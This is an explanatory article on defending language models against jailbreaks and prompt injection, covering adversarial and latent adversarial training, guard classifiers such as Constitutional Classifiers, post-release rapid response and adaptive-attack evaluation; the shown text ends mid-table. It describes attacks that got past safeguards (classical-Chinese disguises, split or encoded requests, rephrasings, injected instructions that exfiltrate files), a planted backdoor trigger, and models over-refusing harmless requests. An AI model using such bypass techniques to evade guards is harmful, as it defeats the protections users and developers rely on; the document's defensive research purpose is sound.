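# Defending Language Models Against Attack: Adversarial Training Before Release and Adaptation After It

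## What the two approaches are and which attacks they answer

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies build these models into chatbots, coding tools and agents (programs that read web pages, send email or run code for a user), and train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Attackers look for inputs that get around this training. Developers defend against them in two main ways. In adversarial training, they generate attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them, usually before release. In post-release adaptation, they monitor the running system for attacks they had missed and change its defences in response.

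Suppose a bank launches a customer chatbot. Its developers have trained it to refuse help with fraud and tested it on thousands of hostile prompts, all in modern Chinese or English. The following week, someone writes an ordinary fraud request in classical Chinese, using archaic words and sentence patterns, and the chatbot complies. This trick is one of six new threats that *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes from the work of Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that runs a commercial safety filter for language models.

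Before launch, the developers could have included classical Chinese in their training attacks if they had thought of it. Otherwise, they could have trained against many other disguises and hoped that the resistance would carry over to classical Chinese. After launch, they can collect real examples of the attack, have another model write variations on them (a step called proliferation), and retrain the filter on the result. Sangfor's automated system does this in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. The exposure window, from an attack's first use until a working defence is live, is longer than the response time because the attack was already succeeding before anyone noticed it.

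Ming and colleagues also describe undisguised harmful requests that pass because nobody had trained the filter to classify them as harmful. For example, a bank's chatbot filter might let through requests for help with gambling.

### How a model comes to refuse, and how attackers get round it

A model's first round of training, on vast amounts of internet text, gives it some abilities its developer wants and some the developer does not. Developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests later, in two steps described by the US standards institute NIST (2025). They first fine-tune the model on a small set of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the second step, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers the reward model scores highly.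 If people prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for explosives, the language model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests.

Safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model can understand some requests that are unlike any of its refusal examples. Such a request may be written in an unusual encoding or a rare language, for example. NIST also lists a different weakness, in which the attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example by assigning it a character to play. Adversarial training is meant to enlarge the set of refusal examples. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers invent attacks that draw out harmful behaviour and then train the model to refuse them.

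A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce output its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak does so for a whole class of harmful behaviours. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user. In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them while working for the user follows them, for example by sending private files to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack violates, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly, calling some attacks by the user "direct" prompt injections and the hidden kind "indirect". Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares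 this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through a form meant for data.

The filter in the Sangfor case is a guard, a separate classifier (often a small language model) that screens a model's inputs, outputs or both. Ming and colleagues give two reasons for having one: retraining the main model is expensive, and a model protected only by its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) has no second defence once someone gets past them. Guards also take little compute to run, with 0.6 to 9 billion weights in the examples they cite. NIST cautions that attackers can beat guards too, and that a guard may fail on the same inputs as the model behind it, in which case two layers protect little better than one. Even a good classifier depends on the software around it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a guard for production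 use, reports that red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) showed that ordinary infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks.

### Measuring a defence

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. A false positive is a harmless request that a defence blocks. Neither the ASR nor the number of false positives means much alone, since a system that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but also blocks every harmless one.

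Suppose developers train a guard on role-play jailbreaks and then test it on 200 new ones. Four succeed, an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. These attacks are in-distribution, meaning they are the same kind as the training examples. The developers then translate the same 200 requests into classical Chinese, and 90 succeed, an ASR of 45%. These attacks are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in kind from the training examples. Finally, the developers send 1,000 harmless requests and the guard blocks 10, a false-positive rate of 1%. A vendor could accurately report the 2% and the 1% to buyers without disclosing the 45%.

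The 2% figure makes the guard look more effective than it is, because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on prompt injection for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and found that attackers with ten tries got through about half the time. If those tries were independent, a success rate of 6.7% per try would produce that result. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from the ones that fail.

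An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences and broke most of them, including many whose designers had measured attack success rates near zero. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) also shows a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed jailbreak templates succeeded 63.2% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 2.4% of the time after the proposed training. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each version of the model. It succeeded 100% of the time against the original and 14% against the hardened one. The training helped a great deal, but the fixed test made the hardened model look safer than it was. On the larger Qwen3-8B, neither kind of attack succeeded against the hardened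 model, though the adaptive attacker had practised on only 15 harmful behaviours and one with more resources might do better.

### Where the contrast comes from

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) describe adversarial training as "often performed pre-deployment" and able to exploit weaknesses that automated red teaming finds, whereas rapid response "adapts to vulnerabilities discovered at deployment time". Rapid response is the more ambitious form of post-release adaptation because it aims to block a whole class of attacks after a few examples. In their experiments, a single example of each attack strategy was enough to greatly reduce the attack success rate.

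Researchers proposed adapting defences after release because no existing method had made a model invulnerable, and people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. They also feared a repeat of what happened in computer vision, where a decade of work and thousands of papers on defending against attacks had led to what the security researcher Nicholas Carlini called "limited progress".

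The vision problem is far tidier than the language one, which is why its history worries people. An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. The attacker may change each pixel slightly, typically by no more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, and wins if the label comes out wrong. Adversarial training then has an exact form:

min over θ of E [ max over |δ| ≤ 8/255 of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here x is the image, y its correct label, δ the change to the pixels, f the classifier with weights θ, and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. E denotes the average over images. The inner maximum is a search for the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights so that even this change does as little damage as possible. With the usual ten search steps per image, a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as a normal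 one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Bartoldson and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Ordinary classifiers labelled almost every unaltered picture correctly, but the best accuracy anyone had reached under attack was 71%. The team raised that to 74% with more computation and better training data. They estimated that accuracy with the same method would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. People also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because in roughly a tenth of them the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted.

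Two years later, little had changed. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model from the public leaderboard RobustBench had 75.28% accuracy under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, so honest users also got less accurate results. However, all 98 models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the lack of progress may partly reflect researchers moving to language models, as well as the difficulty of the problem.

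Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think language models are harder to defend than image classifiers. Text has no equivalent of the pixel limit. Any text might be an attack, so nobody can define the set that the inner maximum should search. There is also no formal definition of "harmful" from which to build the loss. Automatic search works well on images but badly on text, and they report that people still found the worst attacks by hand. They see one reason for optimism, which is that a language model need only avoid certain outputs, while an image classifier has to be right about every picture. But they reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

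The analogy is also weaker because the classifier in the CIFAR-10 contest is frozen, so its defender can't respond to attacks. A company that hosts its own model can monitor the traffic and change the system the next day, and Peng and colleagues want to use this ability. A developer who publishes a model's weights mostly gives it up, because users can run and modify their copies without the developer's oversight.

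### When the attack comes to light, and what the developer changes

When a developer discovers an attack and what the developer changes in response are separate questions. Whether the discovery comes before or after launch, the developer can change the model's weights, the guard, the prompt (standing text that the system adds to each request) or stored examples that the system shows to a model or guard while it works. Peng and colleagues' contrast invites a shorthand that mixes up the two questions, in which adversarial training means changing the model before launch and rapid response means changing a filter afterwards.

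| What the developer changes | Attack known before release | Attack discovered after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested: training on generated jailbreaks | Regular fine-tuning of models already in service, which Rando and colleagues list among developers' answers to prompt injection |
| Guard | *Constitutional Classifiers++*: a guard that went through human red teaming during development | Guard Fine-tuning, from Peng and colleagues: retraining the guard on an observed attack and generated variants |
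| Prompt | RPO, also among the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested: a prompt that its designers optimised against existing attacks | Defense Prompt, from Peng and colleagues: a language model writes a suffix that neutralises an observed attack |
| Stored examples | Sample refusals in the model's input, an earlier method that Peng and colleagues cite | Guard Few-shot, from Peng and colleagues: the guard receives the five known attacks most similar to each request |

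Peng and colleagues simulated a release for their three methods in the right-hand column. They gave each defence a few successful attacks, as if these had come from live traffic.

The methods in the lower rows are attractive because a developer can change a prompt or a stored example without training anything. Ming and colleagues argue that an attack in a new form will match none of the developer's existing rules and prompts, and that a stored attack helps only after somebody has used it, and then only weakly against its variants. They are arguing for their own system, which retrains the guard, but at least their second point is hard to dispute, because a store of past attacks cannot contain one that has not happened yet.

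Adversarial training can be done both before and after release. It means training a model to withstand attacks generated against its current version, which may already be in public use. If the bank's developers generate new classical-Chinese attacks against the live chatbot and train its weights to refuse them, they are doing both adversarial training and post-release adaptation. Sangfor does something similar with its guard. The deployed version grades each batch of generated examples, and the next round of training concentrates on the ones it gets wrong. Developers can also retrain a released agent in a similar way, though changing the weights of a large model takes more compute than changing those of a small guard.

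Guard Fine-tuning can also be used before release. If the bank's red team had discovered the classical Chinese attack a month before launch, it could have run the same procedure on the few examples it had and launched with the repair in place. If the repair worked, the bank would never have been exposed to that attack.

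## How to train a model and its guard against attacks before release

People find attacks slowly, so developers usually automate the search in adversarial training and repeat it as the model's weights change.

### The objective and one round of training

The formula for image classifiers needs some changes before it suits a language model. Someone attacking a classifier is content with any wrong label, but someone attacking a chatbot usually wants a particular harmful answer. The developer wants the model to give a safe answer instead. The formula also has to reward good answers to ordinary questions, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use an objective of this form:

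min over θ of { E_D [ −log p(y | x + δ*; θ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ*; θ) ] + E_U [ −log p(a | q; θ) ] }

where δ* is the δ in T(x) that maximises log p(ŷ | x + δ; θ)

As in the vision formula, θ is the weights and E is an average, here over D or U. The other symbols are:
- p(text | prompt; θ): the probability that a model with weights θ produces the text after the prompt.
- D: a set of harmful requests x, each with a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ.
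- δ: a change to the request. T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ* is the most damaging of them.
- U: a set of ordinary questions q, each with a good answer a.

The first term shrinks as the safe answer becomes more likely, the second shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. In the vision formula, the attacker maximised the same loss that the developer minimised. Here their objectives differ slightly, because the attacker maximises the probability of ŷ, while the developer minimises a sum in which that probability is one of three parts.

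One round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests with their safe and harmful answers.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search T(x) for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely.
3. With that change in place, adjust the weights to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely.
4. In the same update, train on a batch of ordinary questions with no attack.
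5. Start again with the new weights, because the old attacks exploited a model that no longer exists.

Suppose a toy model reduces each request to two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and computes a refusal score s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. It refuses when s is positive. Initially w = (2, 1) and b = −1, so a harmful request at (1, 0) scores 1 and the model refuses it. The attacker may move the request by a distance of 0.5 in any direction. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite w, where a move of 0.5 lowers it by 0.5 × √5, or about 1.12. The request is then near (0.553, −0.224) and scores about −0.12, so the model complies.

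The developer now raises the score at the attacked point. The score rises fastest if the developer adds the point times a step size to w, and the step size itself to b. With a step size of 0.5, w becomes (2.276, 0.888) and b becomes −0.5. The attacker searches again against the new weights and can push the harmful request's score no lower than about 0.55, so the model now refuses everything within the attacker's reach. But the score of a harmless request at (0.25, 0) has risen from −0.5 to 0.07, so the model refuses that as well.

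Ordinary data is included to prevent this. Suppose the same update also lowers the score of the harmless request, again with a step size of 0.5. The result is w = (2.151, 0.888) and b = −1. The guard now allows the harmless request, which scores −0.46, but it also narrowly allows the worst attack, which scores −0.01. A second round of the same kind gives w = (2.295, 0.793) and leaves b at −1. The worst attack then scores 0.08 and the harmless request −0.43, so the guard blocks the attack and allows the request, as the developer wanted.

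Two rounds were enough because the two requests lie 0.75 apart and the attacker can move only 0.5. If the harmless request had been within 0.5 of the harmful one, no weights could have satisfied both demands, and the developer would have had to accept either some successful attacks or some false positives. The developer sets the size of the attacker's allowed move and can adjust it to trade usefulness against robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues trained several versions of a small model, Gemma, with different settings. The results ranged from a model that was highly robust but useless to one that was slightly more useful than the original and slightly easier to attack.

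### Where to search for attacks

The toy attacker could change a request continuously in any direction, but text can only change in discrete steps. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways, and their choice of T(x) largely determines how much compute the training takes and which attacks it covers.

The obvious way to get attacks for training is to have people write them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a guard to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries by hand, watching the guard's score and submitting a passage when the score fell below 0.05. Then GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages, and the team kept only the paraphrases that the guard still let through. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the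 words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new guard on everything collected so far.

The contractors needed 26 minutes on average to beat the final guard with the tool, up from 13 minutes for the original guard. Without the tool they needed 44 minutes, up from 20. Doubling the attacker's time is a modest gain from nearly 19,000 added examples. The guard also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, both before and after adversarial training. This mattered little in the experiment because the story generator could try again, but a chatbot's user would have noticed the rejections.

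Attacks written by people are fluent, varied, and probably the closest to what real attackers send, but each one takes someone time to write. A developer can instead have a second language model write the attacks, and train that model by reinforcement learning to write better ones.

Another way is to search through tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, a training method built around an automatic search that adds tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing them until the harmful answer becomes likely. For a model with 7 billion weights, one such attack took 20 minutes on a high-end chip. To save time, R2D2 kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them gradually, without running any search to completion. Before each weight update, it drew eight attacks from the pool and improved each by five search steps.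 Every 50 updates, it restarted a fifth of the pool. The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours. Running the full search for every attack would have taken more than 1,300 chip-hours.

R2D2 lowered the attack success rate to 5.9% against the kind of search used in its training, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The gains were smaller against attacks that differed from that search.

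Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model, whose training requests were nearly all commands, had learned to refuse commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered some harmful requests if the user asked politely. The usual tests of usefulness missed this because they left out the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message in a real conversation. Without the template, the model answered normally.

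Their own method searches over embeddings instead of tokens. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which can be changed gradually. A program can therefore follow the gradient (the direction in which the harmful answer becomes likelier fastest), just as attacks on images do. In most of their runs, the search took ten steps and could change each embedding by only 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. R2D2 needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model to produce one attack, while the embedding search needed 10 of each. Over a whole training run, the embedding search reduced the number of passes by a factor of at least 299.

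Training on the changed embeddings helped against real prompts, at least for the attacks the team tried, even though these embeddings usually match no text that anyone could type. When the team repeated the fine-tuning without the attacks, robustness did not improve, so the improvement came from the attacks. They also tested a variant that needs no ordinary data. It measures each answer's probability relative to the original model's, which keeps the new model close to the original and so discourages it from refusing everything.

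Latent adversarial training goes deeper. As a model processes text, each layer passes a set of numbers, its activations, to the next. Call the early layers f and the remaining layers g. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input, and the latent version changes the activations in between:

input attack: L( g( f(x + δ) ), y )  
latent attack: L( g( f(x) + δ ), y )

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wanted to cover failures that no developer had thought of. They expected later layers to represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form, so that one change to the activations might stand in for many different prompts. This is a reasonable hope, but the search reaches some activations that no real input can produce, and it can miss failures that real inputs cause. In certain settings, both ordinary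 and latent adversarial training made a language model more responsive to a secret trigger that the team had planted in it.

Casper and colleagues let the attacker push the model towards any error. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead aimed the attack at a specific harmful answer, changing the activations at four layers at once. Combined with embedding attacks, this took about 9 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. Counting passes overstates the difference between the two methods, which was more than 700-fold in passes but about 36-fold in chip-hours. The reduction in computation is still large, which explains why most later work searches for attacks in embeddings or activations.

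### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Once the search for attacks took little compute, researchers turned to two remaining problems with the hardened models. The models refused too many harmless requests, and the attacks they had been trained on were too similar to each other.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, address the loss of usefulness by adding one term to the embedding-space objective. A model stores its embeddings in a matrix with a column for each token. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ to σ_d, measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in each of d independent directions. Their method, ER-CAT, adds

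β · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the average singular value and β is the weight of the term. Training then favours a matrix that stretches all directions about equally. The idea comes from a proof about a far simpler model, in which very large and very small singular values both weaken the guarantee of robustness.

Fu and Wang measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older reference model. Hardening can reduce usefulness sharply. The original Mistral-7B won 91% of comparisons, but it won only 16% after ordinary embedding-space training and 29% after ER-CAT. Vicuna-7B won 77% originally, 37% after ordinary training and 65% after ER-CAT, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often after ER-CAT than after ordinary training. On Llama-3.1-8B, ER-CAT made usefulness worse, at 30% instead of 46%. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the success of every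 attack tested and lowered usefulness by less than two points.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the new term. Fu and Wang weighted the attack part of the objective at 0.5 for the older method and at 0.1 for ER-CAT, so some of the recovered usefulness may come from training less hard against attacks. Changing β between 0.2 and 1 had no steady effect on either usefulness or robustness. A run with the lower weight and no extra term would separate the two explanations. The method is quick to try, since it added no more than about three and a half minutes to training runs of 6 to 16 minutes.

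Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change how training combines the attacks in a batch. Normally it averages their losses, so one dangerous attack among many weak ones has little influence. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average E[L] with

τ · log E[ exp(L/τ) ]

where τ controls how much extra weight the hard attacks get. Suppose a batch holds four attacks with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average is 1, and each attack has a quarter of the influence on the update. With τ = 1 the new formula gives 2.67, and the hardest attack has 95% of the influence. A large τ brings back the plain average, and a very small one leaves only the worst case. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

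The change helped most where attacks still often succeeded after the older training. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average ASR of one embedding-space method from 44% to 21%. Where the older training already worked well, there was little improvement left to measure. One reported drop, from 1.25% to zero, amounts to two successful attacks out of 160. The old problem also returned in a version of Llama-3-8B that resisted every attack in the test but scored only 65% on a set of 40 simple harmless requests.

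Latent methods usually push the model towards one fixed harmful answer or remove the internal signal that precedes a refusal, so the model mostly learns to resist plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce role-play, computer code, hypothetical stories and answers in other languages. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore dropped the fixed answer and searched for many different attacks at once.

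Each round starts with 64 random directions. The program adds each direction in turn to the activations at layer 10 while the model reads a batch of eight harmful requests. It averages the resulting change in the activations at layer 20 over the eight requests, and uses the 64 averages as the columns of a matrix C. The search adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values. The norm grows when each direction has a large effect that is consistent across requests, and when the directions have different effects from one another. For example, two changes of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

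After ten search steps, training updates the weights 20 times. The model learns to refuse harmful requests under all the directions the search has found, and to answer harmless ones as the original model would, even with the directions in place. The next round begins with new random directions.

The search uses no description of what a jailbreak looks like, yet different directions produced role-play, code, other languages and direct compliance. A test on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that this variety matters more than quantity, since training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions protected the model as well as training on all 512. The search takes 0.012 seconds per attack, compared with 0.85 for targeted latent training, because it improves all 64 directions at once. This requires roughly 64 times as much memory for activations during that step.

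The gains were clearest on an attack that disguises requests as code. On Qwen, the new method lowered the attack's average harmfulness score from 23 to 6, while four earlier latent methods lowered it only to between 19 and 20. The new method also raised Qwen's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that look suspicious from 5.6% to 12.5%, though targeted latent training raised it to 21.5%. On Mistral-7B, three of the four earlier methods led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than the new one did. Chen and colleagues had included requests from the same collection as this test set in their training data, so over-refusal on other kinds of suspicious-looking request could be higher. They also acknowledge that adding fixed directions explores only straight lines around the model's normal activations, and real jailbreaks may not lie along them.

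Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, address over-refusal while the model is running. They train the model against latent attacks that remove its refusal signal, and train a small classifier to recognise the activations of requests that look harmful but are not. When the classifier detects such a request, the system shifts the activations towards those of harmless requests, just far enough to change the classifier's output. This corrects some mistaken refusals without retraining the model, but it also gives attackers another target, since a harmful request that fooled the classifier would have its activations shifted in the same way.

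### Training a guard from written rules

A developer can also leave the main model alone and train a guard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a constitution, a written list of what users may and may not ask about. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted list matters because the guard learns from it what not to block.

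The rest of the procedure turns these rules into training data:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on both lists, and then answers them.
2. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise the results, in part with known jailbreak techniques.
3. The same kind of model reads descriptions of known techniques and invents new attacks.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless conversations and train two guards on the whole collection, one for inputs and one for outputs.

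After each token the model writes, the output guard estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. This lets users read the answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a final check.

Step 3 resembles adversarial training, but the attacks come from a language model's knowledge of jailbreaking rather than from an inner maximization to find the current guard's worst failure. However, the developers can see and edit the rules, so they can cover a new danger by writing a new category, generating the data and retraining.

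Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype whose guard covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (uncertainty range about 3,200 to 7,400). No reported jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the team required full detail, the best attacker got answers to six.

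The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version to block help with chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and smaller guards. This version raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, and by more on questions about chemistry. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests succeeded without the guards and 4.4% succeeded with them.

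The thousands of hours of red teaming and the 0.38-point figure in the paper's summary describe different systems. The red teamers attacked a version that refused nearly half of all requests, while the usable version was measured only with automated tests. Anthropic later reported that someone found one universal jailbreak against the first generation in a bug bounty.

Its successor was a response to two weaknesses that further red teaming exposed. Attackers could split a request into pieces and scatter them through a long, innocent-looking input. They could also have the model answer in a code that was only understandable alongside the question. Both tricks worked because one guard checked only the input and the other only the output. However, these attacks also made the model's answers less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 dropped from 74% correct to 49% under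 one such attack and to 32% under another.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three changes. The first is an exchange guard, which reads the answer together with the question. This makes the codes easier to spot but uses 50% more compute than the old pair of guards. The second is a two-stage cascade, which offsets the increase by having a small guard screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there does not block anything.

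The last change replaces the small guard with a probe, which computes the same kind of score as the toy example, w·x + b. Here x is the set of activations the protected model has already produced while writing its answer, so computing the score takes almost no extra compute. Training smooths the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger the probe. When the score is high, a larger guard reads the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the larger guard tend to make different mistakes.

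Red teamers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. The team counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got it to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
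| Exchange guard | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger guard | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the firmest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The refusal figure comes from a month of live traffic in December 2025, when the system made its decisions without affecting users. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original guards, measured from the 0.38 points of 2025. Compared with the older pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two versions in between, which took fewer resources to build, refused even less.

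Despite many hours of red teaming, the evidence that the final system is robust is limited. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the rate they found them in the cascade, they would have found between one and two. The last row of the table therefore shows that the final system held up about as well as the cascade with much less compute, but not that the probe made it harder to break. No one in the program found a universal jailbreak against the final system. The bounty program had found none against the plain cascade either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

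## How to test whether the training holds against attacks it has not seen

Adversarial training nearly always makes the attacks used in training less successful, but developers also need to know how the model will handle attacks it has not seen. They can run three tests of increasing difficulty: try the training attacks on new harmful requests, try types of attack that they kept out of training, and build an attacker that refines its attacks against the finished defence.

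### What a pass at each level means

Testing a model on new requests that use attacks from its training shows whether it has learned to recognise those attacks or has only memorised the training requests. It shows little about how the model handles other attacks. For example, the bank's guard stopped nearly all new role-play jailbreaks but missed many requests in classical Chinese.

Resisting held-out attacks is better evidence, though its value depends on how much those attacks differ from the training ones. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this mostly on text classifiers for simple tasks such as recognising spam. The training attack, GCG, is a token search like R2D2's that adds a short string to the end of the text. After adversarial training, spam classifiers of every size also resisted BEAST, a weaker search that adds tokens in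 the same place. When GCG instead inserted its string 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string went at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it, although the team ran that test only once per model. A developer who held out only BEAST would therefore have overestimated how well the training generalised.

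*ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts one defence through all three tests. The defence keeps the model's weights fixed and learns only how much to amplify or weaken some of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, so it is not adversarial training. Training used 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, which were a mix of plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and GCG attacks. The test used new requests with these three attacks and six others. Across five models and all nine attacks, 3.4% of harmful prompts got through, compared with 29% without the defence. However, five of the six new attacks search for strings of tokens, as GCG does, so the defence had already trained on a similar attack.

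The team then optimised two attacks, GCG and PAIR, directly against each defended model. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. The share that got through rose to 15%. The stronger attacks may not explain the whole increase, because the team had trained this version of the defence only on plain harmful requests.

An unsuccessful adaptive attack shows only that one attacker failed with a given budget, so testers should check that their attacker can beat the undefended model. Obidov and colleagues' adaptive GCG got past the undefended Llama-3.1-8B only 9% of the time, so its 2% success rate against the defended version is weak evidence of robustness. Stronger adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

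Later training can undo earlier protection, so it also matters which version of the model the developer tests. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. With ten attempts per request, simple jailbreak templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model was trained on example answers. The figure rose to 67% after training on preferences and to 90% after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

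### Why simple rephrasings get through

A model can resist the worst attacks that a search finds and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense. The training of the toy model with two-number requests covered only the area around one harmful request, at (1, 0). After two rounds, the model refused everything within 0.5 of that request. If the past-tense version lies at (0, 1), it is about 1.41 away, well beyond the training attacker's reach. It scores 0.793 − 1 = −0.21, so the model complies even though the training worked as designed.

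Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, express the problem as a difference between two averages. Let ℓ(x, y; θ) be the worst loss an attacker can cause by slightly changing a prompt x that goes with a harmful answer y. Then:

- Empirical robust risk is the average of ℓ over the prompts in the training set.
- Population robust risk is the average of ℓ over all the prompts that go with harmful answers in natural language.

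Training reduces the risk on the training prompts (the empirical risk), but users' safety depends on the risk across all the prompts the model may receive (the population risk). A stronger search finds a more harmful change to each training prompt, but it does not add new prompts. Strings found by GCG tend to exploit one model's quirks and seldom work on others. Natural rephrasings often work on many models because the models learned from much of the same text.

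Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates some of the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. Such a model can fill in gaps anywhere in a text, so it can write a prompt to fit a given answer. Ordinary language models are not good at this because they write from left to right. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the team gave the diffusion model a harmful answer and had it fill in the prompt 1,000 times. They kept the 16 prompts per behaviour that drew the most harmful responses from the model they were defending, then ran embedding-space adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts.

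The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 behaviours from another collection. In the last column, a behaviour counts as broken if any attack succeeded.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes to the text | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
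| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
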